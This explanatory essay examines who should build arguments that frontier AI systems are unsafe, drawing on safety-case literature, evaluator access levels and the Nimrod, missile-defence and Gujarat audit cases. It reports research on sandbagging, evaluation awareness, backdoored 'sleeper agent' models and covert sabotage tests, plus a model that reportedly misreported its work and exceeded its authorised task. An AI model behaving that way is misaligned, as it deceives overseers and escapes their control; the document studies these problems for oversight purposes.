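# Who builds the argument that an AI system is unsafe: independence, access and resources

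## What an unsafety argument is and what its authors need

A safety case is a document that lays out, step by step, the reasons and evidence for thinking a system safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Engineers in nuclear power, aviation and the railways have written safety cases for decades, usually because someone else, such as a regulator or a board, has to decide whether the system may run. AI developers (here, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models) now write similar documents before they train, use or release a model. Some publish a related document, the risk report, in which the company assesses the danger from its own models.

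An unsafety argument is a document that opposes a safety case. Like a safety case, it is structured and based on evidence, but its authors argue that nobody has shown the system to be safe, or that it is unsafe. Some writers call it a counter-case or a risk case. A developer can write a safety case whenever it likes, since it has the model, the test results and the staff. People who might want to argue the opposite usually have less access and fewer staff, and those who have as much of both tend to work for the developer.

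### A safety case in miniature

Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, sketch what a safety case for a current model could look like. The scope is a model that anyone with a free online account may use, with an AI assistant that monitors the traffic and flags suspected abuse to a member of staff. The objective is a chance of less than one in ten million per year that the model causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths. The argument is that the model could not cause such an event even if it tried, because it lacks the necessary abilities. The evidence consists of test results, a report from outside attackers, expert opinion on which abilities would matter, and a forecast of how much the model's abilities could grow after release through better prompting and tools. Buhl and colleagues state that they do not claim a case like this would be sound.

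*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes an "inability argument" for one of those abilities, helping a terrorist to build a biological weapon. A red team (people whose job is to attack a system and find its weaknesses) lists the ways a terrorist might use the model. Testing the model on actual weapon-building would be dangerous, so the team designs proxy tasks, such as a set of questions on weapon development, chosen so that a model that fails them could not help with the weapon either. The developer then fine-tunes the model (trains it further on worked examples) to give it every chance of passing. If it still fails, the developer concludes that it lacks the ability. This argument assumes that the fine-tuning brought out whatever the model could do, that the model will not pick up the ability after release, and that the red team is roughly as inventive as the terrorists.

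A defeater is a specific reason to doubt one step or one piece of evidence in a safety case. Rushby (2017), in *Assurance and Assurance Cases*, distinguishes defeaters to the argument from hazards to the system. In the weapon example, the hazard is a terrorist with a working recipe. A defeater would be a sign of sandbagging, meaning that the model deliberately answered the questions badly. The model might still be harmless, but the test would no longer support the developer's claim. Until someone fixed the test, the developer would not have shown that the model is safe.

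That is the weaker of the two conclusions an unsafety argument can reach. The stronger one, that the model is dangerous, needs positive evidence, which can be easier to produce than evidence of safety. Clymer and colleagues point out that it is easy to show a model has a dangerous ability by having it perform the tasks. Showing that it lacks one is much harder, because the ability may be hidden. A single successful run can therefore refute an inability argument, but that run may require a version of the model without its safeguards, which only the developer can provide.

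### Why one author should not write both sides

A developer could in principle write both documents itself. The usual objection is confirmation bias, which *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) defines as seeking evidence for a conclusion already reached while tending to ignore evidence against it. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, is the best-known critic to raise this objection. Her paper *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) restricts the term "safety case" to an argument for why the system is safe, which means the author starts with the conclusion.

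Leveson does not think adding a reviewer solves the problem. In *The Next Accident Awaits* (2014), an exchange on a mailing list for safety engineers, Andrew Rae reported her view that safety cases lead a regulator to think like the people presenting the evidence, when the regulator should act as their adversary. In her own message, Leveson wrote that most of the published safety cases she had seen were incorrect and that reviewers suffer from the same bias as the authors. Unless someone found a way to combat that bias, she argued, having certifiers judge each argument on its own would work less well than prescriptive rules based on historical precedent. Such rules are not much help with AI, because it has so little history to base them on.

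Other specialists take the worry about confirmation bias seriously. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports research finding that it is extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to produce a safety case free of this bias. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reviewed the objections to safety cases and rejected some for resting on false premises, but they judged this one credible.

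In another post on the same list, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, a contributor who had taught logic for decades disagreed. He argued that any psychological effect would occur equally with or without a safety case. He had not seen the bias systematically spoil his students' judgement of arguments once they had learned the subject, and he had found only one study that addressed the question. Classroom experience is weak evidence about a company with a product to ship. But he was right that there is little research, and that has not changed much. Buhl and colleagues found little empirical evidence even on whether safety cases work.

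The same dispute has reached AI. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, argues in *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* that writing a safety case puts researchers in the mindset of arguing for safety, and that incentives make this worse. In his view, the company very likely would not stop if its researchers failed to make a good case, and it would press them to make the case look as good as possible. He would rather have companies publish risk reports that set out the strongest arguments on both sides. A commenter on Redwood's site doubted that the label matters, because writers who leave extreme dangers out of a safety case will also leave them out of a risk report.

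That is one reader's opinion, and no study backs it. If it is correct, retitling the document will not fix it, and the remaining option is to change who writes it. Greenblatt himself grants that pressure to play down concerns would remain after the switch to risk reports.

Clymer and colleagues propose that a third-party red team, "a competent group of third-party experts", write a "risk case" to accompany the developer's safety case. They build on a suggestion by Charles Haddon-Cave, who led an inquiry into the crash of a Nimrod, a British military aircraft. He suggested turning safety cases into risk cases so that evaluators would concentrate on possible failures, whereas Clymer and colleagues would keep both. The two sides would exchange several rounds of argument and meet in person, somewhat as the advisory committees of the US Food and Drug Administration do, and the evaluators would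 then decide on the basis of both documents. Regulators could fund red-teaming organisations so that the risk case gets at least as much expert effort as the safety case. This would be expensive, because a developer can put as many people as it likes on its own case.

A weak argument that a system is unsafe can be mistaken for evidence that it is safe. Greenblatt discusses a version of this worry. Because developers can hide unfavourable evidence, or never look for it, it matters politically whether the default finding is "the companies can't argue for safety" or "there's no compelling evidence for risks". The first sounds like a reason to pause, and the second sounds like permission to continue. He agrees that the burden of proof belongs with the developer, and Buhl and colleagues build the same presumption into the safety case by treating the system as unsafe until someone makes a convincing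 argument that it is safe. If an outside team found almost nothing because it had almost no access, that should not count in the developer's favour.

### Reviewing an argument and building one

Much of what people call independent assessment is a review of the developer's own argument. One example is METR's review of a report in which Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage by two of its Claude models was very low. Anthropic supplied the argument and the evidence, and METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, criticised them. In 2025, METR distinguished this kind of review from a holistic assessment, in which the outside party independently builds a case for risk (or for safety), perhaps with other threat models and another approach. It added that it had taken many of Anthropic's answers on good faith.

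A reviewer works down the developer's list of claims, looking for defeaters, and will easily miss anything the list omits. Clymer and colleagues, following Leveson, say the core problem with the standard procedure is that safety arguments often leave out important threat models and evaluators may not notice. A builder starts with the ways the system could do harm and looks for evidence on each. This takes longer and means asking for documents and tests that the developer had no plan to provide.

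### Four conditions

A team building an unsafety argument needs access to the evidence, the skill and time to turn it into an argument, and the freedom to state that argument in public. Neither the team's funding nor its members' careers should depend on the developer.

Outside evaluators need time, which is easy to underrate. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) observe in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that evaluators with three weeks or less usually cannot design new tests, adapt old ones or re-run the ones that failed. They find the obvious problems and then run out of time. Apollo Research and the British government's AI institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

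An evaluator's freedom to publish depends largely on the redaction right, a developer's contractual power to remove material from the evaluator's public report. Some redaction is reasonable, because developers have legitimate secrets and some findings would help an attacker. Greenblatt proposes a published redaction policy that covers only key intellectual property and very dangerous information. Outsiders would read the full text, check the redactions against the policy, and say publicly whether the developer had removed key evidence of risk.

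Greenblatt suggests a contract under which reviewers accept no pay from any AI company for the next five years. Such a rule is meant to prevent capture, in which a checking body drifts towards the interests of the body it checks. Salaries and future jobs are the familiar causes, but a shared outlook or a need for access can also lead to capture. A team that needs the developer's goodwill to see the next model has a reason to soften its criticism of this one, so the first condition can undermine the fourth.

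### How much a team can see

Access to the evidence takes two forms. Model access is what a team may do with the model itself, and information access is what it may learn about the model and the company. Charnock and colleagues made their taxonomy because the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators without defining the term. They sort model access by depth. With black-box access, the team sends queries and reads the answers. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals and some ability to retrain it. White-box access gives full access to the internals, including the activations, which are the numbers the model computes while producing an answer. Charnock and colleagues then combine model access, information and time into three levels, each of which includes everything in the level before it.

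| Level | Model access | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries before release, including to training checkpoints and to versions without safety training or filters; the model's written reasoning | System prompt, topics excluded from training, list of safeguards and how well the filters perform, the developer's bare assertions about its own tests | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data, control over how the model picks its words, the probabilities behind each word | Tool and run-time settings, detailed description of the developer's test methods | At least 20 business days |
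| AL3 | Reading and changing activations, fine-tuning towards any goal the evaluator sets, full access to the safety filters | Full internal test reports and transcripts, breakdown of the training data, rules on which employees may use what | More than 20 business days |

Charnock and colleagues match the three levels to the Code's phrases "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" processes. They say this is their own reading, which may differ from what the law requires. They judged AL2 clearly feasible for developers. In public information up to January 2026, they found no case of outside evaluators trying white-box methods on a closed commercial model, or of a developer allowing more than the 20 days. The evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 got less time than the lowest level calls for.

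The less one can trust a model's visible behaviour, the more reason a developer has to take the trouble to provide deeper access. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) makes the fullest case that this behaviour cannot be trusted very far. The reason is evaluation awareness, meaning that recent models can often tell a test from real use, and some behave better when they think they are being tested. Apollo had examined this with OpenAI, using the o3 model. When the researchers deleted reasoning in which the model speculated about being tested, its rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such reasoning, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. Nobody can run that experiment through an ordinary black-box connection, because it requires editing the model's reasoning midway.

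Evaluators also need more than the model's written reasoning. Anthropic's researchers looked inside its Mythos Preview model and found signs of unspoken evaluation awareness at a rate of 6.5%, while the model put the suspicion into words at a rate of 0.8%. An outsider with only the written reasoning would have missed most of it. Apollo therefore asks that evaluators get at least the raw reasoning, fine-tuning access, versions with reduced safeguards and the activations. If a developer can suppress evaluation awareness inside the model during its own tests, outsiders should get an equivalent method. Part of this access falls under AL3. Apollo's business is testing models, so it has an obvious interest in wider access, but the Mythos figures come from the developer itself.

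Apollo Research also proposes that external testers should have whatever access the developer's internal testers relied on, unless the developer can show that the external testers do not need it. This parity rule suits an unsafety argument better than any fixed list, because the access it requires changes with the evidence in the safety case. If the developer supports a claim by examining the model's activations, the people disputing the claim need to examine them too.

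Even AL3 would leave gaps, because Charnock and colleagues wrote their taxonomy for tests of dangerous abilities, and an inability argument is mostly about the model. A developer may instead concede the ability and argue that its monitoring and restrictions prevent harm. To assess that argument, a team needs logs, incident records and interviews that show how the company behaves, including whether the monitors were running, how often staff made exceptions and what went wrong. Greenblatt wants a risk report to include employees' own views of the danger and all risk-related incidents, even mistakes that did no damage but would raise the risk later if nobody corrected them. Outsiders can see very little of this information.

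### Who might build one

Four kinds of group can build an unsafety argument. An internal red team consists of employees who attack their own company's models. They can have the best access to the evidence but the weakest claim to independence. A company can also set up a separate internal group that does not answer to the people who want to ship the product, though the company still pays its salaries. Government institutes have public money and may see secret material, but they answer to politicians and must usually ask the developer for the model. Third parties either work under contract to the developer or are wholly independent of it. The independent ones are free to publish what they like but often have only public documents to work from, as with the three counter-cases that outsiders wrote against a Google DeepMind safety case.

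Embedding evaluators is one way to try to avoid these trade-offs. Staff of an outside organisation work inside the developer with almost as much access as an employee. Greenblatt's ideal author for a risk report is an embedded evaluator who has no conflicts of interest, is publicly named and is outside the company's chain of command. He also warns that employees might trust such people less than they trust each other, and that a company may stop circulating evidence that makes it look bad if it knows an outsider can read it.

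## Independent checks in aviation, missile defence and pollution control

Safety cases for AI are too new to show which kind of outside checker works, but older industries have a longer record, which includes failures. The independent adviser for a British military aircraft approved its safety case without reading the reports behind it. Reviewers of an American missile defence system looked for dangers and, by a participant's account, found them. In India, four economists changed how factories chose and paid their pollution auditors, then measured the effects on the audits and on pollution.

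### The Nimrod's independent adviser

RAF Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, and all 14 people on board died. In a speech to the nuclear industry, Haddon-Cave (2017) said that fuel had leaked onto hot pipes in a part of the fuselage that had no automatic fire suppression and that the crew could not reach.

The Nimrod's safety case should have caught this. Regulations introduced in September 2002 required a safety case for military aircraft. The Nimrod's took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to inquiry figures quoted in Pennington's *Normalisation of Deviance*. BAE Systems, successor to the companies that had built and modified the aircraft, wrote the first two phases, and the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team wrote the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser.

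In the executive summary of *The Nimrod Review* (2009), reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, Charles Haddon-Cave called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and concluded that a careful one would have prevented the crash. BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". Some were both, including H73, the fire hazard from the hot pipes. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave the project team and QinetiQ the impression that it had finished the task, and deliberately did not disclose how much it had left undone. The project team later rated H73 "Tolerable".

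QinetiQ had the title of independent adviser, but it is hard to say exactly what it had agreed to do. Haddon-Cave's summary gives neither its fee nor a detailed list of its tasks, and he criticises QinetiQ for never clarifying its role. He also found that the project team had failed to appoint a proper Independent Safety Advisor to audit the case.

Haddon-Cave still thought QinetiQ's role obviously included checking that BAE was rating the risks appropriately and that its reports contained evidence of how each risk would be reduced. QinetiQ did neither. It sent an inadequately briefed person to the critical handover meeting, asked no intelligent questions, and then signed off the work without reading any of the BAE reports. Reading them might well have been enough, because 40% of the hazards were still open and finding the gaps did not require exceptional engineering skill.

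QinetiQ gave its support partly because BAE's presentation was misleading, and partly because of an assumption Haddon-Cave found among everyone involved, that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. People who already believe that will treat the safety case as a form to fill in. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* highlights his description of the work as "archaeological", because the people doing it retrieved old design documents when they should have been analysing the aircraft afresh. This is the confirmation bias that critics of safety cases worry about, and here the adviser shared it with the people who wrote the case. Haddon-Cave called QinetiQ's approach "fundamentally lax and compliant".

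Money is the first explanation most people would think of. QinetiQ was formed from part of the Defence Evaluation and Research Agency, a government body whose job included giving the ministry independent advice on buying equipment. The government split the agency in two in 2001, as the Public Accounts Committee's *Select Committee on Public Accounts Twenty-Fourth Report* recounts, and part-privatised the half that became QinetiQ. In 2006 the ministry still supplied about 57% of QinetiQ's revenue, mostly through contracts awarded without competition, according to National Audit Office figures in The Register (2007). The ministry also still owned 19% of the shares. The adviser therefore earned most of its income from the ministry whose project team needed the safety case finished.

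There is little evidence that money caused this particular failure, even though the arrangement seems to invite capture. Haddon-Cave's summary recommends fixing the "triangular relationships" between the ministry, BAE and QinetiQ, but he criticises laxness, poor briefing and an undefined role. He does not accuse QinetiQ of keeping quiet to protect its contracts. The ministry also depended on QinetiQ. The Register pointed out that much of QinetiQ's business was running test sites and firing ranges that the ministry had to use. With nowhere else to go, the ministry could not easily have punished QinetiQ for raising objections, so QinetiQ could probably have objected more than it did.

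Haddon-Cave's own inquiry also had limited formal independence. Pennington notes that it lacked the statutory powers of a public inquiry, sat in Ministry of Defence premises and borrowed some of its staff from the ministry. Haddon-Cave still named ten people as contributors to the disaster. The Independent counted five from the ministry, three from BAE Systems and two from QinetiQ. The two at QinetiQ were the managers responsible for the task and for its technical assurance.

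Haddon-Cave's task partly explains the difference. He had to find out what had gone wrong, and he and his team read the documents. He also started after 14 people had died, so nobody could tell him that the aircraft was safe anyway. Someone who argues that a system is unsafe before any accident does not have that advantage.

The ministry accepted 80 of Haddon-Cave's 84 recommendations and planned a new independent airworthiness authority. He welcomed both decisions in *Nimrod Review*, a statement issued that December (Haddon-Cave, 2009). QinetiQ commissioned its own review from Sir Robert Nelson, asking him to advise on how to ensure that its safety work was independent. On his recommendation, it created the post of Group Safety Director (GovCon Wire, 2010).

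Haddon-Cave's proposal to bring safety cases in-house, meaning into the ministry, does not carry over well to AI. It made sense for the ministry, which flew the aircraft but had left the safety analysis to a contractor. An AI developer typically builds the model, runs it and writes the safety case, so the work is already in-house.

### A review by people with no stake in the programme

QinetiQ failed as a reviewer, approving somebody else's argument without proper scrutiny. The US Missile Defense Agency tried something closer to building the opposite argument, that a system is unsafe. It commissioned a "non-advocate" safety assessment of its Ballistic Missile Defense System from reviewers who were not there to argue for the programme. The agency was assembling the system, a network of radars, ships, command computers and interceptor missiles, from separately developed parts. Although each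 part already had an active safety programme, the review found a risk of interceptors being launched inadvertently. A participant later attributed this finding partly to the reviewers' different mindset.

The method is public, though most of the findings are not. Pereira, Lee and Howard (2006) describe it in *A System-Theoretic Hazard Analysis Methodology for a Non-advocate Safety Assessment*, using an invented interceptor system as an example. Pereira was the agency's own safety officer for the missile defence system, and his two co-authors worked for an outside company, Safeware Engineering, so the review had ties to the agency.

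The reviewers used a technique developed by Nancy Leveson, the critic of safety cases, which treats accidents as failures of control. They started from the existing list of hazards and drew a diagram of who or what controls what. In the invented system, commanders direct operators, operators direct the fire control software, the software sends orders to the launch station, and the launch station directs the computer on the missile. The reviewers then took every command in the diagram and asked whether it could contribute to a hazard in any of four ways:

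- if nobody gives the command when the system needs it
- if someone or something gives a wrong or unsafe command
- if the command comes too early, too late or out of order
- if it stops too soon

They asked whether the design would allow any of these only in the next stage, when they searched the requirements, design documents and test records for something that would prevent each dangerous possibility.

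One command in the invented system, "fire enable", tells the launch station to start accepting launch orders. The software is supposed to send it only when an operator enters a "weapons free" command and the system is tracking at least one active target. If the software fails to send it, the station cannot launch missiles, which may lose a battle but cannot cause an accidental launch. If the software sends it by mistake, the station becomes ready to fire.

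The written specification did not make clear when a target stops being active. Interviews with the developers showed that operators choose the rules for this and could turn them all off. Old targets would then stay active for ever, so an accidental "weapons free" command would immediately enable firing, even with no threat in the sky.

The reviewers found a second way the same error could happen, during routine testing. The crew periodically connects a simulator in place of a real interceptor, and the software warns the operator if it detects a switch between the two. But the launch station reports the switch only after a short delay, during which a test command could reach a live launcher. In both examples every component worked as its designers intended, so an analysis that looked only for broken parts would have missed both problems.

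This procedure partly forces reviewers into the mindset that the participant described. A safety case author asks why a launch would not happen by accident, whereas the reviewers must ask how it could for every line of their worksheet. The analysis is complete only when someone has examined every command, so reviewers cannot stop once they feel comfortable that the system is fine.

It is unclear how much mindset contributed, because the reviewers also used a different technique and looked at the whole network, while earlier safety teams had worked on its parts. The original engineers might have found the same problems with the same worksheet. The participant was also judging a project they had worked on, and said only that mindset was part of the explanation. I think the case illustrates the role of mindset well but is fairly weak evidence for it.

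The review also depended on access to the developers. The reviewers found the first route to a launch only because the developers could explain what "active" meant, which nobody could have learned from a public document. Timing limited what the reviewers could do with such findings. Pereira and colleagues note that a late review leaves less room to change the design, so some fixes may be new procedures or workarounds for operators.

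Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) recommend in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* that challengers have the explicit goal of finding flaws in the developer's reasoning. They want challengers both inside and outside the company because they think developers will inevitably have blind spots about their own systems. If QinetiQ had been given that goal, it could not have claimed that attending a meeting was enough to do its job.

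### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The Nimrod and the missile review are single cases, and nobody can rerun them with a different checker, but pollution audits have been tested in an experiment. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan report a two-year study of 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, which they ran with the state's pollution regulator.

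Gujarat requires plants with a high potential to pollute to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm. Under the usual arrangement, the plant chooses the auditor and pays it directly, so an auditor who reports illegal emissions can expect not to be hired again the next year.

The auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates (soot and dust), when the true figure was 59%. A suspicious number of their readings fell just below the legal limit.

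The economists assigned 233 plants at random to a new set of rules and left the other 240 under the old ones.

| | Usual arrangement | Experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | Random assignment |
| Who pays | The plant, at a price it negotiates | A central pool, at a fixed rate |
| Repeat checks | None as a routine part of the audit | A separate team measures again at a random sample of plants |
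| Pay for accuracy | None | Added in the second year, based on the repeat checks |

Auditors working under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied with the limit. Auditors who worked under both sets of rules at the same time reported more truthfully under the new ones, which is evidence against the improvement coming only from recruiting more honest people.

The plants then cut their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely emissions vary from plant to plant). This is a modest drop, and most of it came from the worst polluters, who had the most to fear from the regulator. The legal limits had not changed, but the regulator was now more likely to learn how much a plant really polluted.

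The experiment supports the whole package of changes, but it cannot prove that checkers should stop taking money from the companies they check. Random assignment, the central pool and the repeat checks all began together, and no group of plants got the new payment system alone. The auditors may have become honest because the plant no longer paid them, or because they knew that someone might measure the same chimney again. The fixed rate was a separate change from moving the money to a pool, since it stopped plants from shopping around for a cheap audit. Incentive pay came later, but every auditor in the new system got it, so comparing the first year with the second does not cleanly separate its effect from other changes over time.

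The repeat checks are the hardest part to copy for AI. A second team can measure the dust leaving a chimney. Emissions vary from day to day, so one mismatch proves little, but a dishonest auditor stands out over hundreds of readings. Most judgements about AI risk can't be checked against a measurement in this way. If a developer claims that the yearly chance of a catastrophe is below one in ten million, a second team can't measure that chance, and years without a catastrophe would barely test the claim.

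Barrett and colleagues tried to quantify their confidence in a fragment of a safety case about cyberattacks. The fragment had just seven components, but to be 95% confident in the whole fragment, they needed to be about 99.3% confident in each one, because the small doubts about each component add up. They thought that level of confidence would be very hard to reach where it depends on judgements about the future.

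They also tried using AI models as a panel of experts to estimate the probabilities, partly because others could reproduce the result. But reproducing an estimate is a weaker check than measuring a chimney's emissions twice, because a panel can give the same wrong answer every time.

Some of the evidence in an AI safety case can be checked by repeating the measurement, as with emissions from a chimney. If a developer reports that a model failed a set of questions on weapon development, an outside team with the same model and questions can run the test again. Random repeat checks could deter a developer or a hired evaluator from misreporting the score, but they would not settle whether the questions were the right ones or how much danger a given score implies.

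Random assignment would also be harder to arrange for AI than it was in Gujarat. Gujarat had hundreds of plants and a regulator with legal power over all of them, while only a handful of companies build the most capable AI models and few outside teams can assess them. A central pool would settle who pays AI evaluators, but they would still need the developer's permission or a legal right to access the model.

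## Red teams and review teams inside the developer

An internal red team tests the model and reports to the people who have to ship it. The team might show, for example, that the model will explain how to make a nerve agent. A separate internal review group, which reports to someone else, checks whether the red team's tests were good enough and whether the company's conclusion follows from them.

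Anthropic has both. A comment in the forum thread *Frontier Red Team, Alignment Science, Finetuning, and Alignment Stress Testing* describes the Frontier Red Team's job as drawing out what the company's models can do. The Alignment Stress-Testing team has a different mandate, "empirically demonstrating ways in which Anthropic's alignment strategies could fail". (Alignment strategies are methods for making a model pursue the goals its developer intends.)

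### Three lines of defence

Other industries have an established way of dividing these roles. Jonas Schuett, an AI governance researcher, adapted it for AI companies in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022). His *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022) traces the approach to the Institute of Internal Auditors, a professional body that described it in 2013 and updated it in 2020. The table shows how it would work if a developer claimed that its AI model could not help anyone build a biological weapon.

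| Line | Who is in it | What they do about the claim | Who hears the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | The researchers and engineers who build the model | Run the tests and write the claim | Their managers |
| Second | Specialists in risk, safety and compliance | Check the tests and look for mistakes in the claim | Senior management |
| Third | Internal auditors | Check whether the engineers and the specialists did their jobs, for example whether anyone followed up a failed test | The board of directors |

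Reporting lines matter most. An engineer who finds a problem reports it to a manager who has a launch date to meet. If the manager ignores it, the risk specialists may notice, but they also work for executives who want the launch. Internal auditors can bypass the executives and report to the board.

Schuett argues for internal audit teams in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023). None of the leading developers seemed to have one, and he suggested that the first to set one up would probably get most of the PR benefits. That may help persuade a chief executive, but it is also a reason for suspicion, because a company could get the good publicity even if its audit team never found anything.

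Schuett left open how a developer should set up internal audit and what the auditors would do all day. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) takes up four of the practical choices:

- what the auditors should examine besides the tests of individual models
- how much technical information they need
- whether to use employees or outsiders, given that the company wants to protect its secrets and the auditors need independence
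- how often to audit without slowing everyone down too much

The paper leaves the division of labour between auditors, outside evaluators, internal safety teams and the board to future research.

Internal audit would be good at catching the kind of failure that undermined the Nimrod safety case, since an auditor would only have had to ask whether anyone at QinetiQ had read the reports. It is less suited to building an argument that a system is unsafe, because an auditor can confirm that a team ran every test in the company's policy without knowing whether those tests would reveal a dangerous model. Judging the tests takes people who understand the models, and most companies would put those people among the risk specialists.

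### Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team

Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, started the Alignment Stress-Testing team in early 2024 with two colleagues. The team's current size and Hubinger's place in the management structure do not appear to be public.

The team's formal role comes from the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's voluntary commitments on catastrophic risk. *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic* (Hubinger, 2024) describes how the process worked at the time. After testing a new model, staff wrote a capabilities report. If the model's abilities called for protective measures, they also wrote a safeguards report. The policy required feedback from internal teams on both reports, and Hubinger's team was responsible for that review. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decided what to do.

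Hubinger called his team a "second line of defense", which fits Schuett's scheme. The team looks for flaws in other people's work and advises the executives who make the decision. It can object to a release, but Hubinger doesn't say it can veto one.

Hubinger's team also does its own research, which brings it closer than most reviewers to building the argument that a system is unsafe. It deliberately trains or finds models that misbehave so that it can study them. It calls these "model organisms", a term from biology, where researchers give mice a disease in order to study it. In the team's best-known experiment, *Sleeper Agents*, the researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave one year and to insert security holes when it gave a later one. Ordinary safety training then failed to remove the behaviour.

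The researchers built that behaviour in on purpose, so the experiment is no evidence that a model would develop it by accident. But it does undermine one step in a possible safety case, the assumption that safety training would remove such behaviour.

Hubinger sees two uses for these misbehaving models. If developers learn to write good safety cases for very advanced systems, the models serve as test cases, because any argument by which a known saboteur would also count as safe must be wrong. If nobody can write such a safety case, the models are evidence that a company should pause or take some other drastic step. In January 2026 Hubinger and other Anthropic researchers put the first use into practice by testing whether the company's audits would catch an overt saboteur. An audit should at least be able to do this, since an overt saboteur does not hide what it is doing.

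### The review of the pilot sabotage report

The team's best-documented review concerns Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) gives the company's assessment of the risk that the model would sabotage its developer or users in a way that contributed to a later catastrophe. It describes this risk as very low but not completely negligible. Daniel Ziegler and Hubinger wrote the internal review, and the outside testers at METR wrote another. Anthropic published both alongside the report.

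Anthropic (2025) based its conclusion on three claims about Opus 4:

- it was unreliable on complex tasks, especially those needing more than tens of minutes of work on its own
- it could not reliably cover its tracks on such tasks
- it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that stayed the same from one conversation to the next

The report then went through nine ways sabotage might begin, such as the model stealing a copy of itself or planting a flaw in code to help a future model.

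Anthropic's internal reviewers had all the same information as the people who wrote the report, according to Bowman (2025) in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*. Anthropic also gave them the passages it had removed from the public version and asked whether the removals were appropriate. The reviewers checked the facts, did their own analysis of many of the results and wrote what Bowman called basically a critique.

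The internal team disagreed with some of the framing and doubted some of the arguments and evidence, but endorsed the conclusion that the risk was very low. Bowman and colleagues did not accept every concern, and thought more time and discussion could have settled some of the disagreements, but they substantially revised their threat models. They also credited the exercise with supporting changes to how Anthropic trains its models, intended to make a model's written reasoning a more faithful record of how it reaches its answers. METR was reviewing the same drafts, so it is hard to say how much of this was due to the internal team.

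A reviewer had plenty to examine in the evidence on whether Opus 4 could cover its tracks. In one test, SHADE-Arena, the model must complete both an ordinary task and a secret harmful one without getting caught. With extended reasoning switched on, Opus 4 could not avoid mentioning the secret task. Anthropic counted this as reassuring, but admitted that it was not highly confident that this test or its two other sabotage tests had drawn out the model's full ability. All three also relied in some way on reading the model's reasoning, where Anthropic's training had probably discouraged the model from revealing harmful information.

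Nothing depended on the outcome of this review, because Opus 4 had not reached the level of ability at which the policy would require such an argument and had already been on sale for five months when Anthropic published the report. The endorsement is therefore weak evidence of what the company would do if the team refused to give one.

The team had written another report, closer to a real decision, that reviewed the evidence Anthropic had used to conclude that Opus 4 was below the threshold for ASL-4, the company's next level of safeguards. Anthropic gave this review to METR but left it out of the published report.

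The team's part in the 2026 reports is harder to follow. In February Anthropic gave it the redacted passages of the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) received a draft of the team's review, but Anthropic does not appear to have published one, so the team's criticisms and verdict are not publicly known. In April Anthropic also gave the team the redacted text for Mythos Preview, and rated the overall risk very low but higher than for previous models. In August the company raised its rating for catastrophic harm from misalignment to low, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Internal criticism becomes more useful to outsiders as the company's own estimate of the risk rises, which was a good reason to keep publishing it in 2026.

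### OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra

A case at OpenAI in September 2026 is a better test of whether a developer will act on bad news from its own staff. On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October.

Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reported that internal tests had found the model more deceptive than its predecessor. In some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorized task without checking back. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model would rely on external tools when doing so was unsafe.

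Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Journal that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and on telling users about its work. It had improved on what Jain called "model laziness", giving up when a task gets hard. The two results may be connected, because a model that keeps going when it meets an obstacle is more useful but may also push past limits that somebody set deliberately.

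Almost everything known about the decision comes from press reports. Jain said the model did worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations, but Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* notes that the Journal did not say which ones. OpenAI does not seem to have published the scores, so outsiders cannot tell how far the model fell short or whether the company had set the standard in advance.

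According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*, OpenAI abandoned the launch after researchers flagged problematic behaviour. The press reports do not name the person or committee that made the decision. The researchers may have argued against the release, or they may only have reported their results to executives who then reached their own view.

Either way, a negative finding from inside the company stopped a planned launch. The news came out a day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, an awkward time to hold back a product. This counts against Ryan Greenblatt's prediction that a company very likely would not stop if its own researchers failed to make a good case for safety.

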